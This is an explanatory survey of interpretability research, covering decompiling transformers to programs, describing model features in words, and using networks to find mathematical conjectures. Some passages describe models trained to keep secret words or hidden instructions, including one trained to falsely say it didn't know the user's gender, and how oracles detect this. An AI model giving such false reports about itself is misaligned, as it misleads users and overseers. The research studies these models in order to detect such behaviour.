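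Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, worked with recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a list of numbers called the state. Suppose such a network has learned to tell whether it has read an odd number of ones. Its state might then always lie close to one of two points. Their method, MIPS, uses an autoencoder to give such states whole-number labels, here 0 and 1, and works out which state follows each combination of state and input. It then runs a symbolic regression on this table, which in the example would find

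new state = (state + input) mod 2

and writes the result as Python code. MIPS solved 32 of 62 small algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs for the same tasks, solved 30, and 13 of MIPS's successes were on tasks that GPT-4 failed. Together they therefore solved 43. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison reveals little about current language models. The more lasting point is that MIPS doesn't depend on code written by people, because it works only from what the network learned.

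### Rewriting an ordinary transformer as a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, decompiled transformers that they had trained by standard methods. They wanted to test a conjecture from earlier research that transformers trained only on short inputs also handle longer ones when the task has a short RASP program. Theorists had shown that transformers can run such programs, but not that trained ones do.

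Their method first rewrites the whole network in a dialect called D-RASP. In this dialect, *select* gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, as in a language model. Another operation, *project*, turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

At the start, what a position holds is the sum of a part t that depends on its token and a part p that depends on its place in the sequence. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying their contents through a fixed table of weights M. Multiplied out, the score is

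(t + p)·M·(t′ + p′) = t·M·t′ + t·M·p′ + p·M·t′ + p·M·p′

where t′ and p′ belong to the earlier position. Each of the four products becomes one select line. The first one, for example, becomes a table with a row and a column for every token, which shows how strongly an "o" attends to an earlier "b". People can read such a table, unlike the raw weights, and its size doesn't depend on how many numbers the network stores at each position.

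The drawback is the program's length. Each head produces a new version of every variable it receives, and the next layer's heads can compare any variable with any other. With four heads, and with each MLP split into one operation per variable, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. The fourth layer receives 2,000 variables, so it alone needs 4 × 2,000² = 16 million select lines. Huang and colleagues' formula gives 56 lines for a network with one layer and 16,201,616 for one with four. For the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, it would give about 6 × 10³² lines.

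Layer normalisation can prevent an exact rewriting. This step, which real transformers apply throughout, divides the numbers at a position by their spread:

(x − mean) / spread · γ + β

The spread depends on all the variables at once, so their contributions can no longer be separated. Huang and colleagues replace division by the spread with a fixed multiplier, (x − mean)·γ′ + β. They prove that the D-RASP program reproduces the network exactly if this replacement doesn't change the network's outputs. Most of the results depend on whether the outputs change, which has to be tested experimentally.

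### Cutting the program down

The next step removes whatever the network doesn't need. Each connection between components gets a number between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping it. When the procedure cuts a connection, it substitutes a constant, which carries no information about the input. Training then adjusts the probabilities and constants to minimise

(difference from the original network's outputs) + λ × (expected number of connections)

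A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the network less closely, so the researchers try many values and obtain a Pareto front. They first prune connections between whole components, then split the remaining ones into finer pieces and prune again, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

They then try to replace each remaining operation with a simple one from a library. For select, the library includes "the same token" and "the position just before". For the MLPs, it includes an operation that puts a 1 at the largest entry and 0 everywhere else. If nothing in the library fits, they simplify the table by pushing its entries towards zero and whole numbers, or plot the MLP's outputs for sample inputs so a person can work out what the MLP does.

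Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of test inputs, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. This measures fidelity to the network rather than accuracy. The test is strict for long answers because the program must match the network at every scored position, so one wrong number in a copied list of fifty makes that input a failure.

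### Three lines for the most frequent character

One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string. After "o b r o", the correct output is "o". Both the one-layer network and the four-layer network came down to the same three-line program, which in simplified notation is

1. shares = aggregate(token), with equal weights
2. scores = project(shares), multiplying each letter's share by 10,000
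3. prediction = softmax(scores)

The network also receives a marker at the start of the string and another at the end, so there are six tokens. Line 1 averages over them, giving the o a share of 2/6 and b, r and the two markers 1/6 each. Line 2 gives the o a score of about 3,333 and the b and r about 1,667 each. It gives the markers zero so that they can never have the highest score. Softmax, in line 3, turns the scores into probabilities, and the gap is so large that practically all the probability goes to the o. Pruning removed all of the network's select lines and MLPs.

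Another program recognises correctly nested brackets with at most four open at once. Line 1 again computes shares, which raises a puzzle, because the rule concerns the number of open brackets and not their share. The start marker solves it. It occurs exactly once, so in a sequence of n tokens its share is 1/n and can serve as a unit. The condition for allowing another opening bracket is

(share of opening) − (share of closing) < 4 × (share of the start marker)

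and multiplying both sides by n gives the correct rule.

A program for copying a list of distinct numbers uses two rounds of attention. The first records, at each position, the number just before it. The second finds the position where that record matches the current number and outputs the number there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just output 23, it outputs 6 next, because the record at the 6 is 23. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in real language models.

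Not all the programs are as easy to read. Library operations replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLPs. The program for sorting numbers has five lines, but the computation happens in a large table of scores and in an MLP that a person has to interpret from plots. Replacement sometimes also reduced fidelity. One program that counts upwards matched its network on 94% of inputs before replacement and 86% after, which is below the researchers' threshold. The average over all the decompiled networks stayed at 95%.

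### Which networks decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as nested brackets. They trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. For each task they kept the network that did best on long inputs, and for some tasks they also kept others.

| | Generalised to longer inputs, decompiled | Generalised, not decompiled | Did not generalise, not decompiled |
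|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

They take the failures on networks that didn't generalise as "an interesting scientific insight about transformers". They think these networks contain no short program to extract, perhaps because the networks rely on many heuristics that work only at input lengths seen in training.

The best support for this comes from networks trained on the same task. Huang and colleagues could decompile a two-layer network that copied lists of every tested length, but not a four-layer network that was perfect up to 50 tokens and scored 8% on lists of 51 to 100. Since a short program for the task exists, the larger network apparently didn't use it. The two-layer network could be decompiled only at the end of its training. The researchers also checked whether layer normalisation alone caused the failures, by pruning the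 failed networks with the original normalisation left in place. Most still needed a large share of their connections.

Other results suggest that the method misses some programs. The five formal languages in the middle column are the clearest case, because all five networks scored 100% at every length tested. One of them recognised brackets nested at most three deep. The method succeeded for limits of two, four and twelve, and it would be odd if only the network for three had no comparable program. Huang and colleagues attribute all five failures to layer normalisation, which a fixed multiplier couldn't replace, and they accept that the method can fail even when a short program is there. (For one of the five languages, theory predicts that no program of the relevant kind exists, and they suspect that their test strings were too easy.)

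Decompiling is also less closely linked to length generalisation than the table suggests. When the researchers trained ten networks on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting weights, at least three networks decompiled without generalising and at least three generalised without decompiling. For six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but poor on long inputs, they asked for programs that matched only up to 50, and the method succeeded on three. Those three programs are short descriptions of the networks over the range they trained on, but they can't explain why the networks fail beyond it. Two of the networks that failed to decompile had not learned their tasks even at the training lengths, so their failure has little to do with length. The binary addition network was right on 50% of inputs at those lengths, and one of the formal-language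 networks on 68%.

The successes are therefore much more informative than the failures. A success shows that a short program using parts of the network reproduces nearly all of its behaviour, whereas a failure shows only that this procedure found no short D-RASP program once it had fixed the normalisation.

Recovering a program from a network doesn't show that it is the only correct description. The ten networks for finding the most frequent letter all gave the same program, but seven networks that copied lists with repeated numbers gave four different ones. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that all decide whether ten numbers include each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the numbers and two look for duplicates. Networks built from each of the six were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not reveal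 which algorithm a network used. They also cite a recent result that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

### Proving that an extracted program is safe

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy requirements set by people. They argue that no other path guarantees control over such systems, and they expect progress in automated theorem proving and in research on how networks work internally to make this approach practical. With decompilation, a tool would extract what a trained network has learned as a program, a theorem prover would show that the program meets a specification, and people would run the program instead of the network. Tegmark also helped develop MIPS.

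The program for the most frequent letter can be proved correct for strings of any length, which no amount of testing could do. If a letter occurs m times among n tokens, its score is 10,000·m/n, so the letter with the largest m always has the highest score (leaving aside ties and rounding errors). But this conclusion does not hold for the one-layer network, which gave the wrong answer for 1.6% of strings between 101 and 150 tokens long. As with the decision trees that Bastani and colleagues verified, the guarantee covers only the extracted model, and a program that passes the 90% criterion can differ from its network on one input in ten.

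A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, which is available for "the most frequent letter" but not for "harmless". Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to define which actions are forbidden. This is the least convincing part of the proposal, at least for social systems, which nobody has modeled that precisely.

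Some objections predate the proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe general AI is feasible. He argued that any proof about the real world would assume current physics and might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories. He also suspected that a design simple enough to prove safe would need an impossible amount of computing power. The paper also includes the view that mathematical guarantees are impossible for adaptive systems in unpredictable environments.

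Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that people could require a system nobody can decompile to supply a proof of safety with each action it recommends. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple program could check the proofs without anyone understanding the system. This would remove the need for extraction, but the proofs would depend just as much on the specification and the model of the world.

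### What researchers have tried on large language models

Huang and colleagues have not applied their method to a large language model. Their biggest networks have four layers and store 256 numbers per position, and each learned a single task. Bakalova (2026), in a plain-language account of the work, limits the claim to small models and simple tasks. The method also assumes GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most newer language models do not use.

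Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be turned into a short program, because its training data cover grammar, facts about the world and many separate tasks. They find it more plausible that the model contains short subprograms for individual tasks. Induction heads support this, since they carry out the same steps as the program for copying lists. It is still unknown whether the method could isolate such a subprogram in a large model.

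Sun and Toneva have tested real language models, though without extracting programs. Their method estimates whether two networks use the same algorithm by comparing their internal activity with that of altered copies. They applied it to models with up to 2.9 billion weights from the GPT-2 family and the open Pythia family. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is Mary. On a scale where 1 means that the method can't distinguish two networks' algorithms, models within each family averaged 0.73 and 0.92, and pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier findings that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share a different one.

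If the approach holds up, researchers could decompile a small model and apply the result to a larger one that uses the same algorithm. This would help only with tasks for which the small model has a readable algorithm. Sun and Toneva point out that for predicting the next word in ordinary text, it is hard even to write down a candidate algorithm, and a search for the components that matter may return the entire model.

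## Stating what a model has learned in plain words

A large language model does too much for one short program to describe, but a sentence may still describe part of what it has learned. Researchers get such sentences in three ways, which are easy to confuse. They can have one language model describe the internal activity of another, and this description should match the network. They can have people or a language model propose hypotheses about some outcome, based on a network's predictions or on the data themselves, and these hypotheses have to be true of the world. They can also ask a model what it has learned.

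### Describing internal features and scoring the descriptions

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token of text. A single entry seldom has one meaning, because it may be high for several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, which converts the activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The entries in this new list are called features, and many of them are nonzero on one recognisable kind of text.

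An autoencoder can have over a hundred thousand features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) automated the labeling. For each feature, a program collects 40 snippets of text in which the feature is active, marks the active tokens, and has the language model Llama 3.1 70B write a short description. A language model given only the description then scores it.

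In the older scoring method, simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's activation at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 6, 0 and 2 on the words "We will return home again". A scorer given the description "verbs of going back" might predict 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.94, although the description misses "again".

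Paulo and colleagues introduced cheaper methods. In detection, the scorer decides which whole snippets activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees snippets with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. They give these examples for features active on a randomly chosen sentence:

| Description (shortened) | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine pronouns and nouns | 0.95 | 0.88 |
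| Pronouns that signal the start of a quotation | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Verbs of necessity, ability or opportunity | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Guessing would score about 0.5, so the last two descriptions reveal little. People's ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

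Even a high score can be misleading, because these tests use equal numbers of active and inactive snippets, whereas a typical feature is active in fewer than one snippet in 10,000. If a description correctly classifies 95% of each kind, then in 10,000 ordinary snippets with one active snippet among them, it would probably identify that one but also wrongly label about 500 others as active.

Descriptions based only on the snippets with the highest activations tend to be too narrow, while those based on the whole range of activations can be too broad to mean much. Some features are hard to describe by their inputs at all. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but no simple property of the preceding text explained when it was active. For such cases, Paulo and colleagues artificially strengthen the feature and measure how well a description fits the change in the model's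 output. Features with poor fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test, so a low fuzzing score may mean that the description covers what activates the feature when it should cover how the feature affects the output.

### Questions to a second model, and a list of unspoken words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same size:

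h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others it predicted the words just before or after the recorded activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested it on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another test, involving hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%.

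These are real gains on tasks very unlike the training, but an oracle can name the wrong word four times out of five, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. Its answers would then reveal nothing that a reader of the text couldn't work out. The secret-word test largely avoids this problem, because the word isn't in the text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles trained on such secret-keeping models.

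In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method that needs no second model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. The researchers measure how a small change in a layer's activations alters the final layer, at the current token and all later ones, and average the effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a table of numbers J for each layer. For activations h, the lens computes

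word scores = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

where "norm" rescales the numbers and U is the model's own table for turning its final layer into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations dispose the model to say at some point, even if it doesn't say them now. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

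Because the lens is built from effects on output, we would expect some link between its words and the model's reports. The researchers therefore also changed the activations. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, then swapped the lens direction for its choice (soccer) with the one for another item (rugby). The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They also split each concept's full set of activations into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part worked in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the remainder.

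This is much stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the words matter for what the model reports. But the part made of lens directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a concept's activations. The lens also has directions only for concepts that fit in a single token. Its output is a list of words, so a reader has to guess how "nine" and "seven" are related.

### HypotheSAEs

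HypotheSAEs looks for sentences about what predicts an outcome, such as which headlines people click on. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe three steps:

1. An existing network turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites these lists as roughly a thousand features.
2. A regression predicts the outcome from the features, with an L1 penalty strong enough to leave exactly the desired number of them, usually 20.
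3. GPT-4o reads ten texts in which a selected feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, and names the difference. It does this three times, and the program keeps the name that best separates further examples.

The names then face data that played no part in finding them. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, marks which of the new texts fit each name, and a regression on all 20 names at once tests whether each still predicts the outcome. To allow for the number of tests, a name counts only if its p-value is below 0.0025. The table shows how many of 20 names passed on each dataset, compared with three other methods:

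| Method | Headlines and clicks | Restaurant reviews and ratings | Speeches in Congress and party |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 |

Of these methods, NLParam comes closest to describing what a predictor has learned, because it names the units of a network trained to predict the outcome. HypotheSAEs did better with features learned without the outcome, which it used only in the second step. In the study of stretched sheets, however, variables trained only to reconstruct an image predicted the energy badly. That network kept four variables, while HypotheSAEs can choose from about a thousand features, which may explain the difference.

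Headlines that mention being surprised or shocked did better, and those with a question for the reader did worse. Each effect is small. The 15 names that passed had individual AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen winner scores higher than a randomly chosen loser, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All 20 names together reached an AUC of 0.69. For speeches in Congress, 28 of 33 successful names still predicted the speaker's party after Movva and colleagues controlled for 300 partisan phrases from an earlier study. A name can also be more informative than a phrase. Democrats said "oil companies" more often, and the corresponding name specifies that they were criticising the companies.

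Movva and colleagues also prove that a good name for a predictive feature must itself be predictive. Let S be the difference in the average outcome (on a scale from 0 to 1) between texts with and without a property. Then

|S(name) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(name absent), P(feature inactive))

Precision is how often the feature is active when the name applies, and recall is how often the name applies when the feature is active. If both are 0.8, and the name and the feature each apply to a tenth of the texts, S can change by up to 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Most of the effects on headlines were 0.16 or less, so a change that large could in principle erase the whole effect, which is why the test on new data is essential.

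In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better at finding unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, where results have often been disappointing. HypotheSAEs supports the claim about finding unknown concepts, though several of the same researchers developed it.

### The faces that judges jail

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to name what a network had learned. The network predicted from a mug shot whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. The photograph alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of the network's predictions, and by 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. Age, race, skin colour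 and the facial traits that psychologists had studied explained little of this.

Two real faces differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why a network's predictions for them differ. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore altered mug shots to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention while changing as little else as possible. They showed the pairs to paid participants, who guessed which face had the higher predicted chance. With feedback, their accuracy rose from slightly above chance to nearly 70%. The participants then described the difference in words, and many said that one face looked better groomed.

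The researchers had participants name the difference instead of naming it themselves, because people can project ideas onto such images as they do onto inkblots. A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming, the feature participants had named, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The ratings were needed to check the description because a participant can learn to pick the right face without being able to say why. The researchers then made new pairs that didn't differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a heavy or wide face.

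Judges released both kinds of defendant more often. Detention rates differed by 5.5 points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming and by 7 points for heavy faces, even though people working in a public defender's office and a legal aid society hadn't known of either pattern. In a further experiment, participants who played the judge jailed fewer of the people whose faces the researchers had altered to look better groomed or heavier. That supports a causal effect on ordinary people in a laboratory, but Ludwig and Mullainathan don't claim to have established one for judges. (Mathematicians have also named patterns that a network pointed to, with the advantage that they can try to prove them.)

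### Models that state a function they were trained on

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked models directly what they had learned. They trained GPT-3.5 further on 96,000 short Python files about 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 or x divided by 3 and rounded down. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name. A typical file gave one input and one output, and none gave a definition. When asked afterwards what a named function computed, the model could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions. It had more trouble with functions that both multiplied and added.

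A model might often write "x + 14" regardless of what it had learned, so the researchers measured how often it gave each definition for the wrong names. For a model that always gives one of the 19 definitions, this rate is one in 19 on average. Models gave the definitions much more often for the correct names. They could also learn unfamiliar definitions, such as x + 883.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model only on distances from an unnamed city to other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. It named the city correctly 56% of the time. It did worse when they put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them. They take this as a sign that the model worked out the city during training, rather than recalling the examples and solving the problem when asked. The comparison is only suggestive, because training used thousands of examples, far more than the prompt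 had room for.

Reports became unreliable when the training data mixed two functions without naming either. The model learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but was poor at identifying the pair, though better than chance. So a model can learn to perform a task without being able to describe it. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks used to test both, but both models are now old. The scores also measure whether a report matches the true function. If a model makes systematic errors, as the small Llama model did in multiplication, a report that matches the true function doesn't accurately describe what the model computes.

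Anthropic's researchers tested Claude's reports about its current internal state. They told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and started its reply with a claim to have detected one. With nothing planted, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they added the lens direction for "lightning" while Claude read the question, it named lightning instead. It also named the planted concept in most trials with other words. The test shows that the content of a report can depend on the internal state, but it gives little evidence about whether the model can detect a planted thought, because the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves.

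A model can also learn to give false reports about what it has learned. One of the secret-keeping models that Karvonen and colleagues studied used the user's gender to choose its answers, but had been trained to say it didn't know the user's gender.

### What words leave out

"Heavy-faced" covers wide, puffy and round faces, which are not the same thing. Vagueness of this kind shows up when people who had no part in choosing a phrase apply it to new cases, as Ludwig and Mullainathan's raters did. Movva and colleagues used a language model as the rater, which shows that another model can apply the phrase but not that human readers would apply it in the same way. They also hid known topics in a collection of articles and tried to recover them. Of five topics, HypotheSAEs named two exactly and made the others too narrow or too broad, for example giving highways in New York State where the answer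 was roads across the Northeast. (Hypotheses written as code avoid much of this ambiguity.)

Several phrases can also fit the same examples. If a feature is active on "she" and "her", the snippets might not show whether it responds to feminine pronouns or to any mention of a woman. Useful test cases are those for which the candidate descriptions predict different activations, such as a snippet about "the actress". A regression on all the hypotheses together also helps separate them, since a phrase that merely repeats another doesn't improve the fit. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends this to the selection step, so that researchers can account for variables they already know about. The features themselves can also vary. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting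 points often learn different sets of features, so a description that appears in only one training run is weak evidence about the network.

The hardest fault to notice is a description that sounds right but doesn't match the network. A simple check is to compare it with descriptions of other features. Paulo and colleagues found that real descriptions explained the effects of strengthening a feature better than randomly assigned ones did. Changing the activations is a better test than reading more examples, because a wrong description will usually predict the wrong change. Even a faithful description can leave out something the network uses. When Claude continued a passage set in the past, it chose words in the right tense, but "past" appeared in the Jacobian lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place.

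## Finding mathematical conjectures by asking which inputs a network used

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes how to use a trained network to find mathematical statements worth proving. Most of the team worked at the AI company DeepMind, and the others were mathematicians in Oxford and Sydney. The network only has to show that a relation exists and which inputs it involves, and people then work out the formula.

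### From a prediction to a conjecture

The method starts with a hunch that two descriptions of the same objects are related. Davies and colleagues illustrate it with polyhedra, solids with flat faces. One description lists a solid's corners, edges, volume and surface area, and the other gives its number of faces. The mathematicians generate many examples and train a network to predict the second description from the first. If the network predicts better than chance on new examples, there is a relation to look for. A relation may still exist if the network fails, but be too complicated for it to learn.

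They then measure how strongly the predictions depend on each input. For polyhedra, the volume and area should turn out not to matter, and someone looking only at corners and edges could find Euler's formula:

faces = edges − corners + 2

Finally, they look for counterexamples, often in data generated for the purpose, then revise the conjecture and try to prove it.

Davies and colleagues measured dependence with gradient saliency. For input i it is

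rᵢ = average of |∂E/∂xᵢ| over the examples

where E is the prediction error, so rᵢ is large if small changes in the input change the error a lot. The scale of each input matters. Near one metre on Earth, a pendulum's period changes by about 1 second per metre of cord but only 0.1 seconds per unit of gravity, although a 1% change in either has the same effect. The researchers therefore rescaled the inputs first. They also trained a new network on only the inputs with high saliency, to check that it predicted as well as the first.

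### The signature of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Invariants are quantities that stay the same however one moves the loop without cutting it. One of them, the signature σ, is an even whole number computed from a surface whose edge is the knot. Others come from hyperbolic geometry, the geometry of spaces with constant negative curvature. The space around most knots has exactly one such geometry, so its volume is also an invariant. Nobody knew of a connection between this geometry and the signature.

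Davies and colleagues computed invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings. A network with three layers of 300 units predicted the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of the knots held back from training, compared with a baseline of 25%. Signatures are always even, and every wrong prediction was off by 2, the smallest possible error.

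The three inputs with the highest saliency all describe the cusp, a tube around the knot that is as wide as possible without overlapping itself. The tube's surface is geometrically flat and can be cut open into a parallelogram. One side, the longitude, runs once along the knot and has length λ. The other, the meridian, runs once around the tube. If the longitude is drawn horizontally, the meridian has a horizontal part a and a vertical part b. A new network given only λ, a and b was as accurate as the first.

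A plot of the signature against a showed a curved pattern that varied with λ. This led the mathematicians to define a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = λa / (a² + b²)

The slope measures how far the parallelogram leans, and is zero for a rectangle. A path that leaves the meridian at a right angle and follows the tube until it meets the meridian again covers one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number is the slope. In a plot of the slope against the signature σ, the points lay close to the line slope = 2σ. A linear model with the slope as its only input predicted the signature correctly for 78% of knots.

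Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the measurements for two knots:

| Knot | λ | a | b | Slope | Half the slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 | 0.51 | −18.61 | −9.30 | −8 |

Rounding half the slope to the nearest even number gives the right signature for the first knot, but for the second it gives −10, which is off by 2.

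### A failed conjecture and a theorem

The mathematicians first conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ − slope| < c₁ · volume + c₂

Several large datasets supported this rule. The mathematicians then generated about 36,000 unusual knots by braiding four to six strands in a repeating pattern and joining the ends, and some of these knots broke it.

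Twisting explains why the rule fails. Adding q full twists to three strands of a knot that run side by side in the same direction lowers the slope by about 9q, but lowers 2σ by only about 8q. The gap between the two keeps growing as twists are added, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. With two or four strands, both quantities would change by about the same amount. In general, the mismatch appears when the number of strands in one direction minus the number in the other is odd.

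Heavy twisting also creates a very short loop in the space around the knot. The injectivity radius, roughly half the length of the shortest loop outside the cusp, therefore becomes small. The theorem that the mathematicians proved uses it to allow for a larger gap:

|2σ − slope| < c · volume / (injectivity radius)³

Here c is the same for all hyperbolic knots. The largest value any tested knot required was 0.234, and the researchers suggest 0.3 might be enough. Their proof divides the space around the knot into a limited number of tetrahedra, builds from them a surface with the knot as its edge, and calculates the signature from that surface. A second theorem needs only the volume, but first corrects the slope for each short loop that links the knot an odd number of times.

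*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the three-input network "undoubtedly decisive evidence" that the cusp contains almost all the information about the signature. The network was good evidence of this only for knots like those in the data. The injectivity radius is seldom very small in such knots, so a network could predict well without it. But no bound based on volume alone holds for every knot. Davies and colleagues warn that attribution results hold only for the kinds of examples sampled.

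### Permutations with their names erased

Davies and colleagues also applied the method to an old conjecture about permutations, the ways of ordering N items. Swapping two items moves a permutation "up" if it puts the larger one before the smaller, as in 123 → 213 → 231. These swaps form a graph with a dot for each permutation and an arrow for each upward swap. A Bruhat interval is the part of this graph on upward routes between two chosen permutations. Each interval has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, such as 1 + q, which helps describe the basic building blocks of symmetry.

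In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the graph determines the polynomial even without the names of the permutations. This is the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which also covers many other groups. *Shape and class of Bruhat Intervals* (2025) reports that the conjecture has divided experts, largely because the polynomials have a geometric meaning that goes beyond the graph.

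These graphs are too large to study by eye, since the largest for nine items has 362,880 dots. Davies and colleagues trained a graph network on unnamed graphs from a set of about 24,000. It predicted the polynomials' coefficients with 63% to 98% accuracy, depending on the coefficient. When they used only a part of each graph that earlier theory suggested might be enough, accuracy was at least 95% for every coefficient.

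They then calculated a gradient for each dot, kept the top 1%, and examined the arrows among those dots. Swaps involving the first or last of the N items appeared more often than expected, and swaps of neighbouring items appeared less often. The network's input had not included which swap each arrow stood for. The same pattern appeared across ten retrainings, but only for the higher coefficients.

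The mathematicians had not expected this, and it led them to split each interval into a hypercube, the higher-dimensional version of a cube, and a smaller interval for N − 1 items. *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2022) gives a formula for the polynomial based on this split. The proof covers one particular split, which can't be found without the erased names. But every possible split gave the right polynomial for all of the roughly three million intervals with up to seven items, and for more than 130,000 larger ones. If someone proved that every split always works, the conjecture would follow for permutations, because one could then choose a split using only the unnamed graph.

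Mathematicians have since used such splits to give a new proof of a case they had already settled, in which the intervals start from the unshuffled order. Other partial results don't depend on the clue from the network. *Combinatorial invariance conjecture for Ã₂* (2021) proved the conjecture for one infinite group, and *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2026) deals with a single coefficient. Caselli and Marietti still called the full conjecture "widely open" in *Special Matchings, Brenti's Conjecture, and the Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture* (June 2026).

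In October 2026 OpenAI released a manuscript, written by one of its models, that claims to prove the conjecture. The same two mathematicians leave the claim's "eventual status" open in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (2026). *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) likewise reports only that the manuscript claims a proof, and says that a stronger version of the conjecture remains unsettled.

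### Murmurations of elliptic curves

In number theory, examining why a classifier worked revealed a pattern that nobody had been looking for. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − x. For each prime p, number theorists count the solutions when only remainders after division by p matter, add one for a point at infinity, and define

a_p = p + 1 − count

For this curve and p = 5 there are seven solutions, so the count is 8 and a₅ is −2. A curve's rank measures how many independent solutions it has in fractions, and is much harder to compute than a_p. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov investigated why machine learning could predict the rank so well from a limited list of a_p values. They averaged a_p over many curves of the same rank and found that the average rises and falls in waves as p increases. They called the waves murmurations, after the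 shifting flocks of starlings.

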